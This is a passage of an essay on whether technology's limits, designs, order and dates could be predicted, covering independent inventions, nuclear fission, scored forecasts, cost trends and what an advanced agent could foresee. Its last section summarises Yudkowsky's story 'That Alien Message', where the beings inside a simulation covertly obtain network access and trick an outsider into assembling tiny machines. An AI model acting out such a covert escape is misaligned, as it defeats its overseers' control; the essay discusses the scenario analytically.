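Hall and Héroult worked in separate laboratories but under very similar conditions. Both could buy electrical equipment, read the same chemistry and expect to sell cheap aluminium. Their success is good evidence that aluminium production didn't depend on either man, but removing one inventor is a very small change to history. A more demanding test would compare societies that diverged before any of these conditions existed.

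### The Americas and Eurasia

The ancestors of Native Americans came from Siberia at least 15,000 years ago, before anyone farmed. Apart from the brief Norse visits around AD 1000, their descendants had very little contact with Eurasia until 1492. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Spanish recognised much of what they saw when they reached the Aztec capital in 1519, including irrigated fields, cities on a grid, dyed cotton clothes, monumental buildings, and officials who collected taxes.

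The strongest case is farming, which people began independently in at least half a dozen regions, including the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes. They all began within roughly the last 12,000 years, although our species is about 300,000 years old. One likely reason is that the climate became warmer and steadier when the last ice age ended. If that is right, farming was highly repeatable once the climate allowed it, but a forecaster would have needed to know about the ice age as well as the laws of physics to predict it.

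People invented writing three or four times, by Asterisk's count, including once in Mexico or Central America. Yet the Incas ran an empire of perhaps ten million people without it. Their officials kept accounts on knotted cords called khipus, where the type and position of each knot stood for a number. The Incas and the Spanish both kept tax records, but their systems had very different designs.

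No society in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived, although Andean metalworkers smelted copper and made bronze. Iron is harder to smelt. It melts at 1,538 °C, compared with 1,085 °C for copper, and early Eurasian smiths could not melt it. They heated the ore with charcoal to roughly 1,200 °C, so that carbon monoxide from the fire removed the oxygen, and then hammered the waste out of the spongy metal that remained. Eurasians had smelted copper for nearly 4,000 years before iron became common, from about 1200 BC. Andean smelting began in the first millennium BC, so it was at most about 2,500 years old when the Spanish arrived. The Americas may have lacked iron smelting only because European contact cut their independent development short.

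The wheel is a better example for Drago. Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that distant civilisations developed independently, but carts may well have spread across Eurasia from a single origin around 3500 BC. In Mexico, people put wheels on small clay animals but, as far as archaeologists can tell, never on anything that carried a load, even though the Maya built wide, straight roads.

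The usual explanation, which Jared Diamond made famous in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), is geographical. Most large mammals in the Americas, including the horse, had died out by about 10,000 years ago, which left no animal in Mexico to pull a cart. The llama lived thousands of kilometres away in the Andes, and no trade route brought llamas and wheels together.

Drago finds this unconvincing, because llamas can pull carts and people can push wheelbarrows. The wheelbarrow objection is weaker than it looks, because the earliest clear evidence for one comes from China about 2,000 years ago, some 3,500 years after people in Eurasia first had carts. If people surrounded by carts took that long to put a single wheel under a load that one person could push, it isn't surprising that Mexicans with wheeled figurines had not done it by 1519. But the long delay also supports Drago's main point. Barnett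 and colleagues write that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, and the wheelbarrow did not appear that way in either Mexico or Eurasia.

Drago also mentions a Greek device from the second century BC that used gears to calculate the positions of heavenly bodies. Nobody built anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century. That gap is evidence that the dates of inventions are unpredictable, but only weak evidence that a capability can disappear for good, since the technology came back.

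### Why the bicycle came so late

An invention can also come late within a single well-connected society, as the hourglass did. The bicycle is a useful example because only some versions required other inventions first.

In 1817 Karl Drais, a German forestry official, demonstrated a wooden machine with two wheels in line, which the rider pushed along with his feet. A medieval wheelwright could probably have made one, since it needed a beam, two light cart wheels and a steerable front fork. But he would have lacked the idea that a two-wheeled machine stays upright while moving if the rider steers towards the side he is falling to, which is not obvious from a stationary one. Smooth roads were also scarce, and anyone who could afford such a machine could usually afford a horse.

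It then took more than forty years for pedals on the front wheel to catch on. Cranks were centuries old by then, so a missing part again can't explain the delay. In *Why did we wait so long for the bicycle?* (2019), the essayist Jason Crawford considered roads, horses and materials, but thought economic and cultural conditions mattered most, such as how many people had the time and money to tinker. That is plausible, but one late invention isn't enough evidence to tell which of these causes was responsible.

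The later steps did depend on parts. With pedals fixed to the wheel, each turn of the pedals moves the machine forward by π times the wheel's diameter. A 0.7-metre wheel goes only 2.2 metres per turn, so the rider has to pedal frantically. Builders therefore enlarged the front wheel. A 1.3-metre wheel goes 4.1 metres per turn, but the rider sat dangerously high. A chain lets a smaller wheel go as far. If the sprocket at the pedals has twice as many teeth as the one on the rear wheel, a 0.7-metre wheel goes 4.4 metres per turn.

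The chain has to be strong, though. A 70-kilogram rider standing on a 17-centimetre crank, with a sprocket 9 centimetres in radius, pulls on the chain with a force equal to the weight of about 130 kilograms. Hans Renold patented a suitable chain in Manchester in 1880, and the modern "safety" bicycle followed in 1885. A forecaster who knew about the chain might have dated the safety bicycle to within a decade, but from the parts needed for Drais's machine, she could have dated it only to within several centuries.

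Barnett and colleagues offer GPT-4 as a modern example of a short wait. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. As with the safety bicycle, the last thing missing was a measurable input. Inventions that lack only an idea are harder to identify in advance, and if nobody has had the idea yet, they don't appear in any history.

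### Fire on other planets

All these societies lived on the same planet, so comparing them can't show how much technology depends on the planet. In *The oxygen bottleneck for technospheres* (2023), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Adam Frank argue that it depends heavily on atmospheric oxygen. They estimate that fuel burns freely in the open only if oxygen makes up at least about 18 per cent of the atmosphere, compared with 21 per cent on Earth. Complex animals could probably live with much less, so a planet might have intelligent inhabitants but too little oxygen for open fires.

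Fire consumes oxygen, while the other gases in the air, mainly nitrogen on Earth, absorb heat without adding any. At 21 per cent oxygen, each oxygen molecule comes with about 3.8 molecules of other gas, and at 15 per cent with about 5.7. With less oxygen, the same energy therefore has to heat more gas, and below some concentration the flame becomes too cool to sustain itself. The exact threshold varies with the fuel, its dampness and the air pressure. Pottery, smelting and conventional steam engines all require fire.

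Balbi and Frank's conclusion is better supported for the technologies that people developed than for all possible technologies. A species without fire could still hammer natural lumps of copper and gold into shape, as people around the Great Lakes of North America did with copper thousands of years ago. It might polish the metal into curved mirrors and melt things with concentrated sunlight. Nobody knows whether this would lead to advanced technology, since the only technological species we can study had fire from the beginning. But two planets with identical physical laws could have very different histories of technology, so a forecaster would need to measure each planet's atmosphere before making predictions.

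### When competition makes technology look inevitable

Barnett and colleagues recognise that people sometimes reject a technology. They attribute the decline of US nuclear power to the availability of coal, gas and other substitutes. They say human cloning would take decades or centuries to bring any advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. But they hold that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, as nuclear weapons did.

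Drago objects that this can't be tested, because a technology is judged decisive by whether people adopt it. He also notes that the claim has narrowed from all technologies to those with decisive advantages. As examples of technologies that governments did steer, he cites solar and wind power, which subsidies supported until they could compete, and the Apollo programme. Both examples are better evidence that people can change when a technology arrives than that they can prevent it altogether.

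The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave an earlier, more careful version of the determinist position in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that historians who study one invention closely tend to see choices and accidents, while those who compare whole societies over centuries tend to see a pattern that nobody chose, and that both can be right about what they study. He attributes the pattern to competition. Societies that adopt technologies that increase their wealth or military power grow, conquer others or attract imitators, while those that refuse become weaker by comparison.

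Small advantages can be enough, given time. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3 per cent a year while the other grows by 1 per cent, the first is about seven times as large after a century. Even though the people in the slower country may have chosen freely, their choice affects less and less of the world.

The explanation also implies that people have more freedom when competition is weak, which makes it testable in a way that the Mechanize essay is not. Japan fits fairly well. Its gunsmiths made large numbers of firearms during the civil wars of the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country and restricted foreign contact, gun-making declined and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries, though people never gave them up completely. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. A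 forecaster applying Dafoe's idea to a new case would have to judge the strength of the competition and the size of the advantage before knowing whether anyone had adopted the technology, in order to avoid Drago's circularity.

Competition is also limited as an explanation because it acts only on technologies that already exist or that people can at least imagine. It explains well how guns spread from one army to the next, but not how gunpowder was invented, since Chinese alchemists seem to have come across it in the ninth century while looking for medicines.

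### What a rerun would probably repeat

Physical limits would be the same in any rerun of history because they follow from the laws of physics. The record is fairly encouraging for predicting capabilities too. People repeatedly developed farming, cities and written or knotted records, and more than a third of the major inventions Potter examined had at least two successful or nearly successful inventors. But all of these met needs many people already felt. Simonton's model and Clancy's figures give good reason to think that a rerun would miss some less obvious capabilities for a long time and find others that we have missed.

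Inventors repeat each other's designs when few designs work. Hall and Héroult independently developed the same process for making aluminium, and both used molten cryolite as the solvent, because very few substances dissolve aluminium oxide at a manageable temperature. Where many designs work, as with turbines or tax records, inventors have often chosen different ones.

The order would be partly the same. Every society that smelted metal had fire first, and cities nearly always came after farming. Pottery's place in the order varied. People in China made pots about 20,000 years ago, long before they farmed, while farmers in the Middle East had no pots for thousands of years. Barnett and colleagues' claim of "roughly the same order" therefore holds where one technology needs another, but is doubtful elsewhere.

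How closely the dates of a repeated invention match depends heavily on how much history the inventors share. Hall and Héroult developed the same aluminum smelting process within months of each other, but Mesopotamia had writing more than 2,000 years before Mexico did. An invention's uses may be the least repeatable of all. People in Eurasia built war chariots with the wheel, while people in ancient Mexico put wheels on clay figurines of dogs.

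## Predicting when a technology will arrive

Inventors who share the same science often succeed within months of one another, but a forecaster has to predict the date before any of them does. Atomic energy shows how hard this can be, even for people who understand the physics very well.

### The missing fact about uranium

In 1904 Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had recently explained radioactivity together with Ernest Rutherford, suggested that anyone who learned to release the energy in atoms could destroy the earth with it. Miller recounts that Soddy did not believe anyone would learn how. In 1933 Rutherford said publicly that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine", although one historian doubts he was as sceptical as this sounds.

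Szilard, then living in London, read a newspaper report of Rutherford's remarks that September and soon thought of a way to do it. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, then eight, in a chain reaction.

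If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, one neutron becomes kⁿ after n generations. After a hundred generations, a million neutrons shrink to about 27 if k is 0.9 but grow to nearly 14 billion if k is 1.1. A chain reaction therefore needs a material in which k can exceed 1. Tsiolkovsky knew in 1903 that hydrogen burns in oxygen, but Szilard knew of no element that would sustain his reaction.

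Leo Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and spent years considering elements that might sustain one, such as indium. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that the secrecy no longer seemed necessary. In the same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were writing up their evidence that neutrons split uranium nuclei. By the following spring, physicists had shown that each split releases more than one neutron on average. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, on 2 December 1942.

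In 1937, the year he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, George Thomson described the difficulty accurately. He was practically certain that atomic energy existed, but found it "somewhat doubtful whether suitable material exists in the earth". If it did, he thought people would probably manage to release the energy some day. He gave no date and had no good way to choose one.

Physicists could not answer Thomson's question from general theory. With E = mc² and the measured masses of nuclei, they could calculate in 1937 how much energy a heavy nucleus would release by splitting, but not whether a neutron would make it split. A neutron adds about 6.5 million electronvolts to a nucleus of uranium-235, slightly more than the nucleus needs to split. It adds only about 4.8 million to uranium-238, too little for a slow neutron to split it. The gap between these two figures is about a thousandth of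 the energy that holds either nucleus together, and nobody could calculate the behaviour of more than 200 protons and neutrons that precisely.

A physicist with far better methods might have predicted from the laws of physics that a reactor like Fermi's, which ran on natural uranium, would work, but she would also have needed to know how much uranium-235 natural uranium contains. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years and now makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. If humans had evolved 1.4 billion years later, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent, too little for such a reactor.

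People also overlooked evidence they already had. When Fermi's group misread its uranium results in 1934, the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone took her seriously. Sanchez Ron's *The Past is Prologue* describes a similar case in cosmology. Several mathematicians found that Einstein's equations allowed an expanding universe, but only Georges Lemaître treated this as a description of the real one. His colleagues paid little attention until Edwin Hubble published his observations in 1929.

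Even after the discovery of fission, experts disagreed about when the technology would arrive. Miller reports that in 1940 a British committee under Thomson thought the American work was probably "a wild goose chase". Two years later, with wartime funding, the Americans had a reactor running.

The novelist H. G. Wells predicted the timing of atomic energy more accurately than most physicists. In *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist discovers how to release atomic energy in 1933, the year Szilard thought of the chain reaction. But novelists have predicted many dates, and people remember the accurate ones. To learn whether anyone can forecast reliably, researchers have to score whole lists of forecasts, including the failures.

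### Scoring old forecasts

The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It contains 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurd mistake). *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 per cent had an average rating of 2 or better. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

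Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser points out that the top of that range, odds of five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought everything on the main list was likelier than that. On this reading they were very overconfident.

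Older forecasts did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened later and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists were no more accurate about their own fields than other people were. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which fits the earlier evidence that uses are especially hard to foresee.

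A forecast that a technology will exist by 2000 can be right even if the technology arrives decades early. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test, under which a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to come true between 1997 and 2003. The project verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. An extension of the project to 1,055 forecasts again found that shorter forecasts did better.

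Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30 per cent rule to forecasts of ten years or more and found a higher success rate. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37 per cent) succeeded. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the work, had chosen the source documents partly for their rigour, which may explain some of the difference. Across all subjects, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did about as well as forecasts for ten. However, the rule allows a thirty-year forecast to be nine years out and a ten-year forecast only three, so this doesn't show that distant dates are as easy to predict.

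Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. In 2018, ten senior US Army scientists each rated the forecasts in their own field from 0 to 1. A forecast scored 1 if the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

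| Forecasts | Number scored | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | 100 | Judges' average rating | 45% |
| Technology, up to 10 years ahead | 310, with the next row | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% |
| Technology, more than 10 years ahead | 310, with the row above | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Technology, 10 years or more ahead, from documents chosen partly for rigour | 128 | Within 30% of the forecast's length | 37% |
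| Military technology for 2020 | 81 | Available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Kott and Perconti's test was much easier to pass, because a technology that arrived in 1999 counted as much as one that arrived in 2017. Their list also contains contradictory forecasts. One author expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy other aircraft. And the score leaves out technologies that appeared by 2020 but that no forecaster had mentioned. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and consider such misses as serious as false predictions.

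Albright found a similar gap between fields. About 80 per cent of forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than 50 per cent in other fields. He suggests that computers were already becoming steadily more capable in 1967 while their costs fell, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

### Why timing is harder than possibility

Fye and colleagues found that expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while numerical methods were better at predicting when. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern Branwen similarly argues that forecasters are often surprisingly good at seeing that something is possible and that people will want it, but usually get the timing wrong. As a result, the inventors who act on the idea first often fail, and someone else succeeds with it later.

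Forecasts of when a technology will arrive go wrong partly because it cannot arrive until all its parts are ready. Suppose it needs five parts, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready by 2035. The chance that all five are ready by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A forecaster who checks the parts one at a time may find each one promising and expect the technology too soon. This cannot be the only source of error, though, since Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early.

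Researchers also disagree about how accurate futurists have been overall. In *The track record of futurists seems … fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy reviewed predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought Asimov had done quite well and Heinlein badly, and concluded that the record gives no strong reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. Later that year the programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and judged that most had been wrong far more often than right. He also thought the scoring Karnofsky relied on was too generous. Because they chose different people and graded vague statements differently, their results don't settle how accurate a typical futurist is.

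In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) is pessimistic about learning much from any of these records. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a 50 per cent success rate reflects overconfidence or a fair assessment of the odds. Researchers also seldom have a simple rival method for comparison, and without one, a high score may mean only that the questions were easy. Fye and Mullins used models of random guessing for this comparison, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by them.

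In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that avoided some of these problems by asking for dates and probabilities on precisely worded questions. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The typical answer was 2030 among specialists and 2035 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a single question, but it shows that careful forecasters can also expect a technology much too late.

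### Forecasting from trends

In Mullins's study, 48 per cent of the forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, compared with 16 per cent of those based on expert opinion. The comparison is imperfect because half of the 80 trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. But researchers can test trend methods on hundreds of past cases, which is an advantage regardless of this comparison.

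The most famous trend is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. In its general form, the law is that a technology's cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt).

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is the time in years, and μ is the rate of change, which is negative if the cost is falling. In historical data, μ is about −0.50 for transistors (a fall of 39 per cent a year), −0.10 for solar panels and −0.02 for American milk.

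Wright's law relates cost to experience instead of time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent whenever the total number built doubled. If x is the total number built so far and c₁ is the cost of the first, then

c = c₁x^(−b).

A fall of 20 per cent per doubling means that 2^(−b) is 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

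Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast when production grows exponentially. If x grows as e^(gt), then c is proportional to e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with μ = −bg. The forecasts differ when production suddenly speeds up. If a government orders ten times as many solar panels, they should get cheaper sooner under Wright's law, but not under Moore's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate in tests on past data, and that the two laws usually err in the same direction by similar amounts. *Forecasting technological innovation* (2012) also reports that forecasts based on production are more accurate than those based on time. If greater production actually causes costs to fall, the date at which a technology becomes cheap depends partly on how much of it people decide to buy.

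Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They use the natural logarithm of the cost, y, and assume that it follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with variance K². The shocks accumulate, so an unusually bad year raises all later costs.

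A forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then projects it τ years ahead. Two things can go wrong. The τ new shocks add a variance of K²τ. Her estimate of μ also has a variance of K²/m, and the same mistake recurs every year, so after τ years it contributes τ²K²/m. The total variance of her error is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

If K is 0.1 and she uses ten past changes to forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10), or 0.2. One standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.447, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.447, or about 1.56. If she forecasts a cost of $100, the true cost has about a two-thirds chance of falling between $64 and $156. For a twenty-year forecast, the factor is about 2.2. These figures assume that she knows K. If she estimates it from the same ten changes, the variance is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 9/7, and the ten-year factor becomes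 1.66.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how well she could predict a date. Suppose a product will sell once its main component costs 63 per cent less, and μ is −0.1. She should expect the cost to fall that far in ten years. An error of 0.447 in the logarithm of the cost equals about four and a half years of progress, so even with a steady trend and the right model, she has only about an even chance of being within three years of the right date, as Fye's rule requires.

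Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies by making forecasts from each past year, up to twenty years ahead, using only the five previous changes in cost. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts, once they allowed each shock to be correlated with the next. However, they had dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power would not have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

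Solar panels are a more recent test. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5 per cent that they would cost as much or more in 2030. If the price had kept falling by 10 per cent a year, it would have reached about 27 cents by 2024. The actual fall was considerably larger. Chinese manufacturers were by then selling panels for roughly 10 cents, partly because they had built too many factories.

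Physical limits can show when a trend must end. Suppose a chip uses 4,000 times Landauer's minimum energy for each bit it erases, and engineers halve that energy every two and a half years. Since 4,000 is about 2¹², they would reach the minimum after about twelve halvings, or thirty years. The trend cannot continue beyond that unless they build chips that avoid erasing information. It may well stop earlier because of cost.

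### Before there is a trend

Farmer and Lafond's method requires a technology's present cost and several past changes in that cost. In 1937 atomic electricity had no price, so there was nothing to extrapolate. A forecaster could have plotted the energy of particle accelerators, which was rising very quickly, but the curve would not have shown when fission would be discovered. Hahn and Strassmann discovered it without an accelerator, using equipment that would fit on a table.

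The US National Academies warn that abrupt changes are hard to predict by following gradual developments, because a technology may exist for many years before it causes one.

A forecaster has more evidence when the missing input can be measured, like the chain for the safety bicycle. Around 1900, she could have tracked the falling weight of petrol engines and estimated when one would be light enough for an aeroplane. This would have been only the earliest possible date, because something else might also have been missing. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine of about 52 horsepower for his aeroplane in 1903, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights', but the aeroplane fell into the Potomac River on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

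## How much an advanced agent could anticipate

A better reasoner with Langley's drawings might have predicted that his aeroplane would crash into the river. To pick the Wrights, two bicycle makers in Ohio, as the likely winners, it would also have needed to know about their work. How much an advanced agent could anticipate therefore depends on its information as well as its reasoning.

### Three kinds of advanced agent

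Three hypothetical agents differ in what they can use to predict technologies. The first belongs to an older civilisation and has a catalogue of every technology that civilisation has built. The second has only the fundamental laws of physics and enormous computing power. The third has the same laws and computing power, plus detailed observations of the people whose inventions it wants to predict.

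The archivist can look designs up, as Cocks's colleagues at GCHQ could have done with the American encryption method. Each entry proves that a capability is feasible. A gap is much weaker evidence that something is infeasible, since the older civilisation may have missed it. The catalogue also records only one order of invention, which was partly an accident of that civilisation's history. If the archivist had records of a hundred civilisations, it could forecast dates as a life insurer does, using data such as how long each one took to get from copper to iron.

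The calculator can derive limits and search for working designs, but even with enormous computing power it can examine only a limited number of them. Suppose it ran on the sun's entire output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and used only Landauer's minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules on each candidate. In a billion years it could examine about 4 × 10⁶³ candidates. That would cover every protein of up to 48 amino acids, but many useful proteins have hundreds. So the calculator, too, needs theories that rule out most candidates without examining them.

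An agent that knows only the laws of physics also doesn't know which planet it is forecasting. Picking out one star among the roughly 10²³ in the observable universe takes only about 76 bits, less than a computer uses to store ten letters, but the agent can't calculate those bits from the laws. Predicting people's choices would take far more information. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ connections between its cells, so storing one bit about each would take about 12,500 gigabytes.

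The surveyor can see who is working on what, which parts they lack and how much money they have left. This helps most with predicting dates, but wherever small differences grow, its forecasts still become less accurate further into the future. If the errors in a forecast double every month, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten months. Many inventions don't depend on such details, though. Seven people were close to discovering stainless steel, so the surveyor could have been confident that someone would discover it without knowing who would be first.

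| Target | Archivist | Calculator | Surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Those its civilisation worked out | Those it can derive from the laws | The same as the calculator |
| Capability | Everything in the catalogue | Whatever its search finds a design for | Also which capabilities people want |
| Design | Designs that work | Some designs that work | Also which ones people are likely to choose |
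| Order | The order in its own history | Only which technologies need others first | Also which parts people still lack |
| Date | None, unless it has many histories | None | A range that narrows as the date approaches |
| Use | Its own civilisation's uses | Only what physics rules out | Early uses, with less confidence about later ones |

### What three frames of an apple could reveal

A surveyor might need far fewer observations than people would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, makes this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which a video from another universe reaches people through changes in the brightness of stars. About once a second, a star brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256. The first frame is a string of 4,194,304 bits and takes seven weeks to arrive. The people in the story, who are much cleverer on average than real ones, work out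 that the string is a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. One of their two leading theories is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second frame arrives ten years later and fits this theory, so they start on the laws of motion, which they have to correct after the third. The inhabitants of the other universe think very slowly and don't realize how much they have revealed.

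Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

His standard of ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program that could produce the data as a hypothesis, and gives a program L bits long an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. As data arrives, it discards programs whose output doesn't match. On average, one new bit of data can remove at most half of the remaining weight. A single colour frame from a basic webcam contains about 7 million bits, while the known laws of physics fit on a few pages, so in principle the frame could narrow the possibilities enormously. No computer can carry out the full procedure, because that would require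 knowing which programs eventually stop.

The computational physicist and blogger titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits don't help. Once a few frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, each further frame adds very little information, and many theories fit equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with the same constant strength. Newton's theory fits only if there is an enormous unseen mass below the picture. Two apples falling side by side seem to count against it, since they don't visibly attract each other.

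Newton's law gives two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, a mutual attraction of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal calculates that in ten seconds they would move by about the width of a hydrogen atom. Each apple would actually move 1.3 nanometres, about thirteen times as far, because its acceleration is the force divided by its mass, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. A webcam could not detect either movement, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in 1798, but he used lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

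A similar calculation can test the claim about general relativity. At thirty frames a second, the first and third frames are a fifteenth of a second apart, and an apple dropped from rest falls 2.2 centimetres in that time. Under Newton's law, gravity strengthens slightly as the apple falls, so it travels about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres further than it would under a constant pull. That is a quarter of the width of a hydrogen atom. Replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's changes the distance by roughly 10⁻¹⁹ metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. All three theories predict the same pixels, so the frames do not change their relative probabilities.

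So titotal is right about the fall itself, but this doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky's claim. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, and titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would find it fairly likely. But if he meant only that it would be under consideration, the apple contributes nothing, because in Solomonoff induction every computable theory is under consideration before the first frame arrives.

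Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the frames show more than a fall, because apples and grass need chemistry, and the laws behind chemistry might point towards the rest of physics. titotal illustrated this argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics whose code contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An ideal reasoner would have to allow for the possibility that the frames were made the same way.

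In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky had already answered the complaint that too many theories fit. He imagines an Earth where physicists reach general relativity slowly, by adding corrections to an older theory. They then insist that nobody could have found it from the drift of Mercury's orbit alone, since many makeshift theories would explain that drift. The real Einstein found the theory with very little evidence of this kind. In 1915 he showed that it accounts for the unexplained part of the drift, 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century, without adjusting any constants. But he also had good evidence that light travels at the same speed for every observer and that all materials fall at the same rate. A single measurement can do more to narrow down the theories than any amount of video that they all predict equally well.

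Yudkowsky apparently also rejected a piece of evidence that seemed to support his claim about a superintelligence. In the online discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, someone cited a program that had found physical laws in experimental data. One commenter objected that the program's makers had set it to look for conserved quantities and had chosen a case where this helped. In another comment, apparently by Yudkowsky, the writer agreed that the result did not support his claim and called the work mostly a "rigged demo".

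Even if the apple revealed every law of physics, the reasoner would only be in the calculator's position. Three frames contain no information about uranium ore or bicycle makers. The end of *That Alien Message* is more relevant to technology. The humans eventually order protein-like molecules from laboratories in the other universe and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix the vials that arrive in the mail, and the molecules assemble into tiny machines. By then, however, the humans have gained access to the aliens' network and read their physics papers, so they are using the results of the aliens' experiments.

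### Foreseeing success but not the method

People who try to predict an advanced agent are like a club player facing a chess grandmaster. She can be fairly sure that she will lose. In the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

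A weaker chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves nearly as well as she can predict who will win. If she always knew what the grandmaster would play, she could play those moves herself and be just as strong. She can guess some of them, such as an obvious recapture, but even if she were right four times out of five, her chance of predicting forty moves in a row would be about 1 in 7,500. Similarly, people might reasonably expect an advanced agent that wants a better battery to get one, without knowing what the battery will be made of.

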